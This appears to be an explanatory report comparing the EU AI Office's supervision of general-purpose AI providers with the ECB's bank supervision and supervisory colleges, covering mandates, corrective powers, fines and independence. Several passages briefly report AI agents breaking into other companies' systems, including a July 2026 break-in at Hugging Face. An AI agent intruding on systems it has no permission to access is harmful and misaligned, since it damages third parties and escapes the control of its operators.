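# The EU AI Office compared with the European Central Bank's bank supervision and supervisory colleges

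## What are the AI Office, the Single Supervisory Mechanism and supervisory colleges?

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers build them into many products. The AI Office works under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which calls these companies "providers". The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) is the system in which the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities have jointly supervised the euro area's banks since November 2014. A supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities from different countries that supervise one cross-border bank. All three deal with firms whose business and failures spread across borders more easily than public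 authorities can act across them.

### What supervision means

Legislators make rules, and courts and enforcement authorities punish firms that break them. Supervisors work between these two stages and can act before a breach. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Wills defines supervision by two powers. The authority has continuing access to a firm's unpublished information without having to open an investigation, and it has discretion over how to respond to what it learns. Wills takes the model from bank supervisors, who can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, look at a new product before its launch and demand changes when a pattern worries them. They may respond with an informal warning, a delay or a formal sanction.

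Bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, shows how supervision differs from making rules and from punishing breaches. EU legislators set the minimum that every bank must hold, and the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, drafts the technical detail. The ECB then checks that each bank meets the minimum. According to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*, it can also set higher requirements where financial stability calls for them, so a bank that complies with every general rule may still have to make changes. Fines for breaking the rules are a separate, later step. The Council of the European Union's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* page lists the system's tasks as checking compliance, detecting weaknesses early, and ensuring that they are corrected before they threaten the wider financial system.

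In the essay, Wills both describes supervision and argues for it, but openly acknowledges its drawbacks. Discretion can become arbitrary treatment, and it leaves firms unsure how to comply. Supervisors may grow too deferential to the industry they oversee, especially when it pays far better than the state. An authority that holds companies' secrets also becomes a target for hackers. Bank supervisors have long faced these problems, which is one good reason to compare the AI Office with them.

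The AI Office fits the definition only loosely. It prepares guidelines and organises codes of practice, which is close to rule-making, and it investigates infringements, which is close to policing. How much continuing contact it has with providers between those two activities depends on its practice as well as its legal powers, and it has been an enforcer for only four months.

### The Single Supervisory Mechanism

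Until 2014 each euro area country supervised its own banks, although many of those banks had long operated in neighbouring countries too. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013), which created the SSM, sets out in its preamble what EU governments thought was wrong with this arrangement. Several national authorities each saw part of the same banking group, and they could interpret the same rules differently or make contradictory decisions about its subsidiaries. They did coordinate, but in the governments' view the crisis had shown that "mere coordination is not enough". Banks and states had also weakened each other, because doubts about a country's public debt hurt the banks established there, and doubts about those banks hurt the public finances that might have to rescue them.

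According to the preamble, governments wanted supervision "unfettered by other, non-prudential considerations", that is, by anything other than the soundness of the bank. The usual suspicion was that national authorities were lenient with their own countries' banks. In the Greens/EFA press release *EU banking supervision* (2014), Sven Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament who had steered part of the legislation through it, called national supervision "often lax". Both statements come from people defending a law they had just made, so they are better evidence of why the SSM was created than of how well any particular national supervisor had done its job.

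The immediate reason for creating the Single Supervisory Mechanism was a deal on bank rescues. On 29 June 2012 euro area leaders agreed that the European Stability Mechanism, their common rescue fund, could put capital directly into troubled banks once an effective single supervisor existed. Countries that might share the cost of rescuing a bank had an interest in who supervised it before it failed. There were also older reasons for common supervision. The EU had decided on a single rulebook for banks in 2009, and common rules achieve little if each country applies them differently. The European Parliament had been asking for some form of European supervision since 2000. Governments chose the ECB because it already had expertise in financial stability and many national central banks were already supervising banks.

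The ECB took over bank supervision on 4 November 2014, after a year of preparation that included a check of the biggest banks' balance sheets (ECB, 2014). It started with 120 significant banking groups, which held 82% of the euro area's banking assets, while national authorities kept the day-to-day supervision of some 3,500 other banks. According to the ECB, the system now covers 21 euro area countries, with more than 100 significant banks holding about 85% of total assets and around 2,000 smaller banks. A bank is significant if its assets exceed €30 billion or if it is one of the three biggest in its country. It can also qualify through its economic importance, cross-border activity or direct help from the European rescue funds.

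A joint team of ECB and national staff supervises each significant bank day to day. Above these teams, the Supervisory Board plans the ECB's supervision and drafts its decisions. The Board has a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and one representative of each national supervisor, according to the Banco de España's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* page. The Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body, has the final say under a "no objection" procedure, in which a draft becomes a decision unless the Council objects. National supervisors, such as BaFin in Germany, directly supervise the smaller banks, although the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them at any time.

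### Supervisory colleges

Colleges are older than the SSM, and their supporters drew a different lesson from the same crisis. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the major economies, sets the international standards for colleges. In 2010 it described them as multilateral working groups of supervisors whose common purpose is to improve the continuing oversight of an international banking group as a whole. The home supervisor is the authority where the group has its head office, and the host supervisors are those where it has subsidiaries or branches. Each supervisor sees one part of the bank directly and needs the others' help to see the rest.

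Supervisors of global banks had been making such arrangements, with one partner or with many, for decades. According to the Basel Committee, they began turning these into formal colleges in the years just before the financial crisis, and did so faster afterwards with support from the G20 group of large economies. EU legislators made colleges compulsory for cross-border banking groups after 2008. The Committee published its first principles for colleges in 2010. When the Basel Committee (2014) revised them, it said that the crisis had highlighted how important colleges were to supervising international banks.

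Euro area governments concluded from the crisis that coordination had fallen short, while the Basel Committee concluded that the world needed more and better coordination. These views are compatible because countries that share a currency and a rescue fund can put their banks under a common supervisor. The United States, Britain and Japan have no such arrangement with one another or with the EU, so a college is about the most that can be achieved for a bank that operates in all of them. The ECB itself sits in colleges for banking groups that operate beyond the SSM countries.

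### The AI Office and the AI Act

No comparable disaster preceded the AI Office. The European Commission set it up through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024* (2024), about seven weeks after negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act and before legislators formally adopted it. The stated reason for acting so early was to start preparing for the law as soon as possible. The decision, which took effect on 21 February 2024, placed the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The Office's first officials were to come from the department's existing staff, and its operating money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme.

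The AI Office's tasks under the decision include building tools to evaluate models, watching for unforeseen risks, investigating possible breaches and helping to prepare the Commission's decisions. Its tasks also include speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe. The organisation chart on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page has the same mixture, with units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance alongside units for innovation, robotics, health and "societal good". The SSM began by taking over work that national supervisors already knew how to do, whereas the AI Office had to learn to supervise under rules that nobody had enforced before.

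According to the EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*, a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The dates that matter most are these:

- February 2025: the first eight bans took effect, among them the ban on social scoring, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page records.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of model providers began to apply. So did the provisions on the Act's institutions, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted among its most critical foundations.
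- 27 July 2026: the 2026 Omnibus came into force, an amending regulation with which the European Union widened the AI Office's competence over certain AI systems.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect, as it announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: a ninth ban began to apply, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
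- 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI systems will apply, first to uses such as recruitment and then to AI inside regulated products. The European Commission notes that the Omnibus postponed both.

For a year, model providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. It could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, remembers the earlier approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But on 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026,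 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

All providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter rules apply to systemic-risk models, which are those that reach a defined level of capability or that the Commission designates. Their providers must also evaluate the models and assess risks such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Commission legally holds the powers over both groups, and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exercises them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes the result as a hybrid in which the Commission alone enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the finished products that people use. The national bodies that check products already on sale are called market surveillance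 authorities.

Two other bodies give advice. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It coordinates national authorities and offers guidance, whereas the ECB's Supervisory Board, despite the similar name, drafts decisions about individual banks. The Commission selects the 60 independent experts on the scientific panel. They support the AI Office and national authorities, and they can send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began.

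### Why compare them

Large banks and the developers of the most capable AI models are alike in three ways that matter to a supervisor. First, there are few of them. A little over a hundred banks hold most of the euro area's banking assets, and Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models. Second, when something goes wrong, the damage spreads beyond the firm. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. Third, the firms understand their own products much better than any authority does. Wills points out that governments have turned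 to supervision in other fields with the same imbalance, such as aviation and nuclear power. Banking is the closer precedent for the AI Office because the EU has already had to settle how a central bank supervisor and national authorities share the work.

The comparison is limited mainly because a college is a forum for cooperation, while the AI Office and the SSM are supervisors. Under the standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, colleges "generally are not intended to be decision-making bodies" and do not replace national supervision, so it would be unfair to criticise a college for lacking inspectors. Colleges are useful here because they help supervisors deal with a firm when some of the relevant authorities are in other countries, a problem that neither the ECB nor the AI Office can solve alone. The three arrangements compare as follows on the main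 points.

| | AI Office | SSM | Supervisory college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Providers of general-purpose AI models and of some AI systems | More than 100 significant banks directly, about 2,000 others through national supervisors | One cross-border banking group per college |
| Purpose and powers | Enforces the rules on models and promotes AI; the Commission can order corrections and impose fines | Keeps banks sound; the ECB can raise capital requirements, impose sanctions and withdraw licences | Gives its members a shared view of the group; generally takes no decisions itself |
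| Independence | Part of a Commission department | Part of the ECB, separate from monetary policy | No institution of its own; each member answers under its own law |
| Daily supervision | Units organised by subject | A joint supervisory team for each significant bank | Each member supervises its own part of the group |
| Inspection | Information requests and model evaluations; on-site inspections for AI systems within its competence | On-site and off-site inspections | Members inspect under their own powers |
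| Expert advice | Scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser | Specialist teams on the staff | Members' own staff |
| National authorities | Advise through the AI Board and supervise most AI systems | Staff the joint teams, sit on the Supervisory Board and supervise smaller banks | Are themselves the members |
| Supervisors outside the EU | A general task of international cooperation | Memoranda of understanding, which are written cooperation arrangements | Can take part as home or host supervisors |

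## What is each supervisor for, and what can it order?

The ECB supervises banks to keep them sound, while the Commission makes providers of general-purpose AI models follow the rules and control the risks their models pose to others. The ECB can therefore order a bank to change how it runs its business, whereas the Commission can mostly order changes to what a provider does with a model.

### Legal bases and aims

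The Council of the European Union gave the ECB its supervisory role under Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets national governments, by unanimous vote, give the ECB "specific tasks" in prudential supervision, the oversight of a bank's financial soundness. The European Parliament only gives an opinion. Article 4 of Regulation 1024/2013 lists nine tasks. National authorities keep the rest, including consumer protection, payment services and the fight against money laundering.

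Under Article 1 of the regulation, the ECB works towards the safety and soundness of banks and the stability of the financial system. It must also treat banks in different countries equally, so that no bank gains by moving to a more lenient country. Article 25 forbids it to pursue any other objective when it supervises. The preamble mentions depositor protection as a result of sound banking, not as a separate task.

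The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 TFEU, the EU's general power to align national laws for the sake of the single market. They used the same article for the 2026 Omnibus, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 1 of the amended Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists several aims: a better-functioning single market, wider use of trustworthy AI, protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The Commission's task towards model providers is narrower. Under Article 88, it alone has the power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. Article 55, in that chapter, requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess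 and reduce the risks that these models may pose at EU level.

This mandate does not cover a provider's financial health. The Commission has no ground to act against a provider that borrows heavily and loses money for years, as long as its models comply. The ECB, by contrast, mainly supervises a bank's capacity to survive losses.

The legal bases also determine how easily legislators can change each mandate. Every EU government must agree to any change to the ECB's tasks. The Commission suggested in 2012 that governments amend Article 127(6) to allow the ordinary legislative procedure, but they have not done so. The AI Act already falls under that procedure, which requires only majorities in the Parliament and the Council. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), and legislators adopted it the following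 July, widening the AI Office's competence within two years of the Act's entry into force.

### Which banks the ECB supervises directly

Besides banks with more than €30 billion in assets, the three most significant in each country and those that turn to the European rescue funds for direct help, Article 6(4) of the Council of the European Union's regulation normally covers any bank that meets one of these tests:

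- its assets exceed 20% of its country's annual economic output (GDP), unless they are below €5 billion;
- the national supervisor considers it important to the domestic economy, and the ECB agrees after its own assessment;
- it has subsidiaries in more than one participating country and large cross-border business, and the ECB decides that this makes it significant.

The GDP test and the three-bank test cover banks that would be minor elsewhere. A bank with €6 billion of assets qualifies in a country with a GDP of €25 billion, because its assets equal 24% of GDP, but a bank of that size would hardly matter to Germany as a whole.

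The ECB lists 110 banks under its direct supervision. It reviews their status every year, and also when a banking group's structure changes. For example, the Creditas group came under direct supervision on 11 June 2026 after it bought controlling stakes in the MeDirect banks, according to the ECB (2026). The ECB can also take over the supervision of any smaller bank, even one that does not meet the usual tests for direct supervision. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* for 2025 records that it now uses this power as the ground for supervising a bank that had previously qualified as one of the three most significant in Lithuania.

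### Which models fall under the stricter rules

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", regardless of the size of the company behind it. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These are a computer's basic calculations, so the threshold measures how much computing went into training the model. The amount of computing is only a proxy for capability, but it is easier for developers to measure. The Commission must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

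A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that a model will meet it. In the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

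The number of companies with systemic-risk models is less certain than the number of significant banks. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, which would at least identify their developers. The best available figure comes from the information requests of August 2026, which went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). These companies provide general-purpose models of all kinds, and Mätzler notes that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The number of systemic-risk providers is therefore probably well below the total.

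Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the European Commission's help page for the Act.

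A bank that becomes significant moves to a new supervisor under broadly the same rules, whereas the provider of a model that enters the systemic-risk class keeps the same supervisor but takes on new duties. The Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for every model in use, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm WSGR points out.

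### Permission to operate

Every bank in the euro area needs a licence. The ECB decides on these licences, even for the small banks that national authorities supervise from day to day. A founder applies to the national supervisor, which either rejects the application or sends the ECB a draft approval. The draft takes effect unless the ECB objects, normally within ten working days. The ECB may object only if the applicant fails to meet the conditions in EU law. It also decides whether a buyer may acquire a large stake in an existing bank.

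The ECB also vets bank managers. They must be "fit and proper", which broadly means having the experience, reputation and time for the job. The ECB can remove a member of a bank's management body at any time if that person does not meet the requirements.

Under the AI Act, a provider may release a model in the EU without a licence or the Commission's approval, although it must have its documents ready and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative in the Union. The Commission does not vet the provider's managers or owners either. A bank has to prove that it meets the conditions for a licence before it opens, whereas the Commission needs a reason to intervene against a model that may already have millions of users.

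### The yearly review and bank-specific capital

The ECB reviews each significant bank every year in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. Its staff look at the bank's business model, governance and risk management, and at the risks to its capital and its liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time). They score the bank from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). Under Article 4(1)(f) of the Council of the European Union's regulation, the ECB can then impose extra requirements on that bank alone for capital, liquidity or published information.

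Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, which is the value of its loans and investments adjusted for risk. Under the general rules it needs total capital of at least 8%, or €8 billion, before further buffers. If the review finds weaknesses and the ECB adds 2.5 percentage points, the bank needs another €2.5 billion. The bank keeps this money, whereas it would have to hand over a fine. But capital is an expensive way to fund lending, and the bank may have to lend less or pay smaller dividends until it satisfies the ECB. Its managers know the next review could raise or lower the requirement.

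The AI Act provides for no yearly graded review, and the AI Office does not have to examine each provider at fixed intervals. The Commission also has no requirement it could tighten slightly for one provider and relax a year later. Such a requirement would be hard to design, because a bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, whereas a financial reserve would not stop a model from helping someone carry out a cyberattack. A graded review without a capital requirement would be easier to copy.

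### Orders to correct problems

Under Article 16 of its founding regulation, the ECB can order a bank to act if the bank is breaking the rules. It can also do so without a breach if the bank is likely to break the rules within 12 months, or if the supervisory review has found that the bank's controls, capital or liquidity do not properly cover its risks.

The ECB's milder orders require a bank to report more often, improve its internal controls or produce a plan with a deadline. The ECB can go further and demand extra capital, stop dividends, or limit bonuses that would prevent the bank from keeping a sound capital base. In more serious cases, it can restrict the bank's operations or order it to sell activities that endanger it. As a last resort, it can withdraw the bank's licence, after which the company can no longer operate as a bank. Before doing so, the ECB must consult the national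 supervisor and allow time for other remedies, including an orderly winding-up.

The Commission's list, in Article 93 of the Osborne Clarke text, is much shorter. The Commission may ask a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the summary of training content and representatives in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
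- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The law calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. According to WSGR, the AI Office says in its published guidance that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. Article 93 also provides for a "structured dialogue" before a request. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments at that stage, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. Such commitments can be more detailed than anything the Commission could order on its own, but they depend on what the provider is willing to offer.

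Withdrawal and recall come from product-safety law, which the AI Act also applies to finished AI systems. They apply to a product, so the provider of a recalled model could still sell its other models in the EU, while a bank without a licence has to stop banking. A recall is also less effective once users have downloaded a model, because the company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot retrieve users' copies.

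After several incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

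### An example: weak risk controls before any harm

A bank's risk managers might report to the head of trading, whose risks they are supposed to check. Even if the bank has lost no money and has more capital than the general rules require, the ECB can act under Article 16 if it concludes in its review that this arrangement does not ensure sound management. It can order the bank to make the risk managers independent, set a deadline, and require extra capital in the meantime. If the bank does nothing, the ECB can restrict the business concerned and sanction the bank for disobeying its decision. The ECB must normally hear the bank before deciding, but it can act provisionally when the financial system is in urgent danger.

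Suppose a provider of a systemic-risk model has the same weakness. The team that wants to release the model also makes the final judgement on whether it is safe, and nobody independent checks the result. If the provider has signed the Code of Practice, Measure 8.1 commits it to assigning four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret these commitments, notes that they reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It gives Measure 8.1 the most attention because that measure most needs clarification, so providers may reasonably be unsure how much independence is enough.

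The AI Office would probably start with a dialogue and written questions. The Commission's next step is harder than the ECB's, because its power to request compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duty to control systemic risk. To order better risk controls, it would first have to evaluate the model and reach a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. That condition is easier to meet when a model is dangerous than when a company is badly organised. An evaluation might find nothing alarming in the company's current model, even though the same decision-making could let a dangerous one through next year.

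The Commission can still fine the provider if its weak controls infringe Article 55, though departing from the Code does not prove an infringement, because the Act allows other ways of complying. The Commission can also accept binding commitments or restrict the model, but a restriction would be a drastic response to a fault in the reporting lines. A provider may well reorganise voluntarily to avoid a long dispute, which would give the Commission the result that the ECB can order.

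### How large the fines can be

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines on model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 18 of the SSM Regulation caps fines on banks at 10% of annual turnover, based on the whole group's turnover if the bank belongs to a larger group. For a firm with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million under the AI Act and €2 billion under Article 18.

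| Annual turnover | Maximum fine for a model provider | Maximum fine for a bank at 10% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €10 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €50 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €2 billion |

The fixed amount of €15 million matters only to providers with turnover below €500 million. It could ruin a very small company, but the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

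Article 18 sets an alternative ceiling on bank fines of twice the profit the bank made, or the loss it avoided, through the breach. A bank that gained €1.5 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion. The ECB can directly fine banks under these ceilings only for breaches of EU law that applies to them directly. Much banking law consists of directives, which each country turns into national law, and the ECB has to ask the national supervisor to open proceedings for breaches of those national rules. An older regulation governs sanctions for disobeying the ECB's own decisions.

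The Commission's power to fine is simpler. It can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, failed to answer a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or ignored a request for measures. In the Osborne Clarke text, the maximum fine in all of these cases is 3% of turnover. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to provide information or access. The 1% limit appears in Article 99, which concerns misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

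The Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A bank can also go to the Court, but it can first ask for a review by a board of five outside experts at the ECB. The board gives its opinion within two months.

The difference between the 3% and 10% caps on fines probably matters less than it seems. The ECB can impose a cost on a bank for bad risk management every year by setting a higher capital requirement, without proving any offence. The Commission cannot impose a routine cost like this on an AI provider, so the provider's willingness to cooperate depends more on the threat of a fine or of losing access to the EU market.

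### Is the AI Office a supervisor yet?

The AI Office is arguably still an enforcer of rules, since it does not license or grade providers, and the Commission can order better control of systemic risk only after an evaluation. The EU learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, criticized this and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A bank supervisor would be embarrassed to learn of a serious failure that way. But the break-in happened before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, so it is weak evidence of how the AI Office has worked since August.

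The best reply comes from Article 92 of the Osborne Clarke text. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model "to investigate systemic risks", without suspecting a breach. The law mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a particular occasion for such an evaluation, but does not require an alert. If the evaluation leads to serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, again without showing a breach. Wills's definition of supervision included discretion over how to respond to what an authority learns, and the Commission clearly has some here.

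Early practice also supports the reply. Before the powers took effect, Christoph argued that the AI Office could show its intentions through its first information requests. Writing to all signatories of the Code would create a routine basis for supervision, while waiting for a specific failure would signal reactive enforcement. Three weeks after it gained the power, the Office sent requests to more than 30 companies. Borak notes that the requests followed several high-profile hacking incidents, which may have influenced the timing. Still, the Office would have had no reason to write to so many firms if it were interested only in those incidents.

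However, a single round of questions is much less than the ECB's yearly cycle. The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but it can investigate systemic risks only in systemic-risk models, and it must consult the AI Board before each evaluation. The Office has the legal power to supervise the most capable models, but it has not yet shown that it will use that power regularly. It may not need a new law to do so, because Article 92 does not appear to prevent it from planning a yearly evaluation of every systemic-risk model. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources.

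## How independent is each from the Commission, governments and industry?

The ECB supervises banks under treaty guarantees of independence from governments and the Commission. The AI Office has no such guarantees, because it is part of the Commission and follows its instructions. The Commission is legally independent of national governments, but it also makes policy, supports European industry and negotiates trade, any of which could affect its decisions about an AI company. A supervisory college can't be assessed for independence as a whole, because each member acts under its own law.

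### Legal status and instructions

Independence has several parts, and an authority may have some without the others. It depends on whether the authority is a separate legal person, who makes the final decisions, who may give it instructions, how its leaders are appointed and removed, who funds it, and whom it answers to. Accountability is included because an authority that answers to nobody can treat firms arbitrarily or neglect its work.

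The ECB has its own legal personality under Article 282 TFEU, so it can own property and can sue and be sued in its own name. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission. Any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission, so a provider challenging a decision about its model would have to sue the Commission.

Article 130 TFEU forbids the ECB to seek or take instructions from EU institutions or national governments. Article 19 of Regulation 1024/2013 applies the same ban to members of the Supervisory Board and extends it to instructions from private bodies. The members include the national supervisors' representatives, who must act in the interest of the EU as a whole. For example, the representative of BaFin, the German supervisor, may not take instructions from the German finance ministry on how to vote on a German bank.

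Commissioners have similar protection. The European Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), bar them from taking instructions from any government, although they work under the authority of the Commission President. Their officials are not protected from instructions within the Commission, and the same rules require Directors-General, who head the departments, to help the President and the Commissioners achieve the Commission's priorities. The responsible Commissioner can therefore instruct the AI Office, but the US government cannot lawfully do so.

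### Appointment and dismissal

The ECB chooses a candidate to chair the Supervisory Board through an open selection, the European Parliament approves the choice, and the Council appoints the candidate. The chair serves a single five-year term, and so has no reason to please the people who would decide on a renewal. The Council can remove the chair only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post, and only if the ECB proposes it and Parliament agrees. Most members of the Board represent national supervisors. They have weaker protection at EU level, and their job security depends largely on national law.

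The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) has no rules on how the Office's head is appointed or removed. The head is a Commission official, and the Commission can move them to another post. The responsible Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is not much more secure in her post, because a Commissioner must resign if the Commission President asks.

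### Fees and budgets

Under Article 30 of Regulation 1024/2013, the ECB pays for bank supervision with an annual fee on the banks. The fee depends on a bank's importance and risk profile, and the total may not exceed what supervision costs. A finance minister who dislikes a decision therefore cannot cut the supervisors' budget in response. Although the industry funds its own supervisor, a bank cannot withhold the money, because the fee is compulsory and the ECB sets it.

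The AI Office relies on its department for staff and competes with other programmes for EU budget money. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* summarises New York Times reporting that staffing and budget constraints have hampered enforcement of the AI Act (Uuk, 2026). Tight budgets are common in public bodies, so this does not prove political pressure, but keeping the AI Office short of staff would be one way to weaken it deliberately.

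The AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to pay supervisory fees, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel. The Commission already collects such fees under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. It charges the largest platforms and search engines up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income, or at most €5 million for a company with a net income of €10 billion. Legislators could copy this arrangement for AI providers without making the AI Office a separate agency, but the Commission would still control how the Office used the money.

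### Accountability to Parliament

The ECB must send the European Parliament and the Council a yearly report on its supervision. The chair of the Supervisory Board presents it to Parliament in public, attends hearings when the responsible committee asks, and can discuss confidential matters in private with the committee's chair and vice-chairs. The ECB must also answer questions from members of Parliament, and national parliaments can invite the chair to discuss banks in their country. Parliament can criticise the ECB's supervision, but only the ECB itself or the Court of Justice can change supervisory decisions.

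Parliament has a stronger power over the Commission, because it can force all the commissioners to resign. This takes two-thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all members of Parliament. Members are unlikely to go that far over the Commission's poor handling of one AI company, so in practice they rely on questions and hearings. The chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board must appear before Parliament, but the AI Act does not require this of the head of the AI Office, which leaves Virkkunen to answer for the Office politically.

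### How the ECB decides on a bank's capital

If a joint supervisory team concludes that a bank needs extra capital because its risk controls are weak, the team drafts a decision, and the bank normally has two weeks to comment. The Supervisory Board then votes on a complete draft by simple majority. Each of the 21 national supervisors has one vote and the other members have six between them, so the supervisor from the bank's own country cannot block the draft alone.

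The draft then goes to the Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's six Executive Board members and the governors of the euro area's 21 national central banks. Under the no-objection procedure, the Council has at most ten working days to stop the draft, or 48 hours in an emergency, and must explain any objection in writing. If the national supervisors concerned disagree with the objection, a mediation panel tries to resolve the dispute. Since 2017, the Governing Council has delegated some routine decisions, such as straightforward approvals of bank managers, to senior ECB managers.

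The Supervisory Board cannot take final decisions because the treaties recognise only the Governing Council and the Executive Board as the ECB's decision-making bodies. Legislators therefore created the non-objection procedure, which lets banking specialists settle the content of a decision while the Governing Council remains legally responsible for it. No finance minister votes on the Supervisory Board or the Governing Council. The Commission may attend Supervisory Board meetings as an observer if invited, but it has no access to confidential information about individual banks.

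### How the Commission decides on a fine

Now suppose the AI Office concludes that the provider of a systemic-risk model has neglected its duty to control risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began, governs the proceedings and assigns every formal step to the Commission. Together with the rules of procedure, it produces this sequence:

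1. The Commission opens proceedings on the basis of the AI Office's work and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply.
2. The AI Office prepares a draft decision within its department. The responsible Commissioner has to agree to it.
3. The Commission's Legal Service checks that the draft is lawful, and other departments with an interest in the matter give their opinions. These could include the department for trade.
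4. The Commissioners adopt the decision together, either at a meeting, where 14 of the 27 must vote for it, or by written procedure. In a written procedure they normally have at least five working days to react, and the draft is adopted if nobody stops it.
5. The Secretary-General, the Commission's most senior official, signs the note that records the adoption. The decision then legally counts as signed by the responsible Commissioner.

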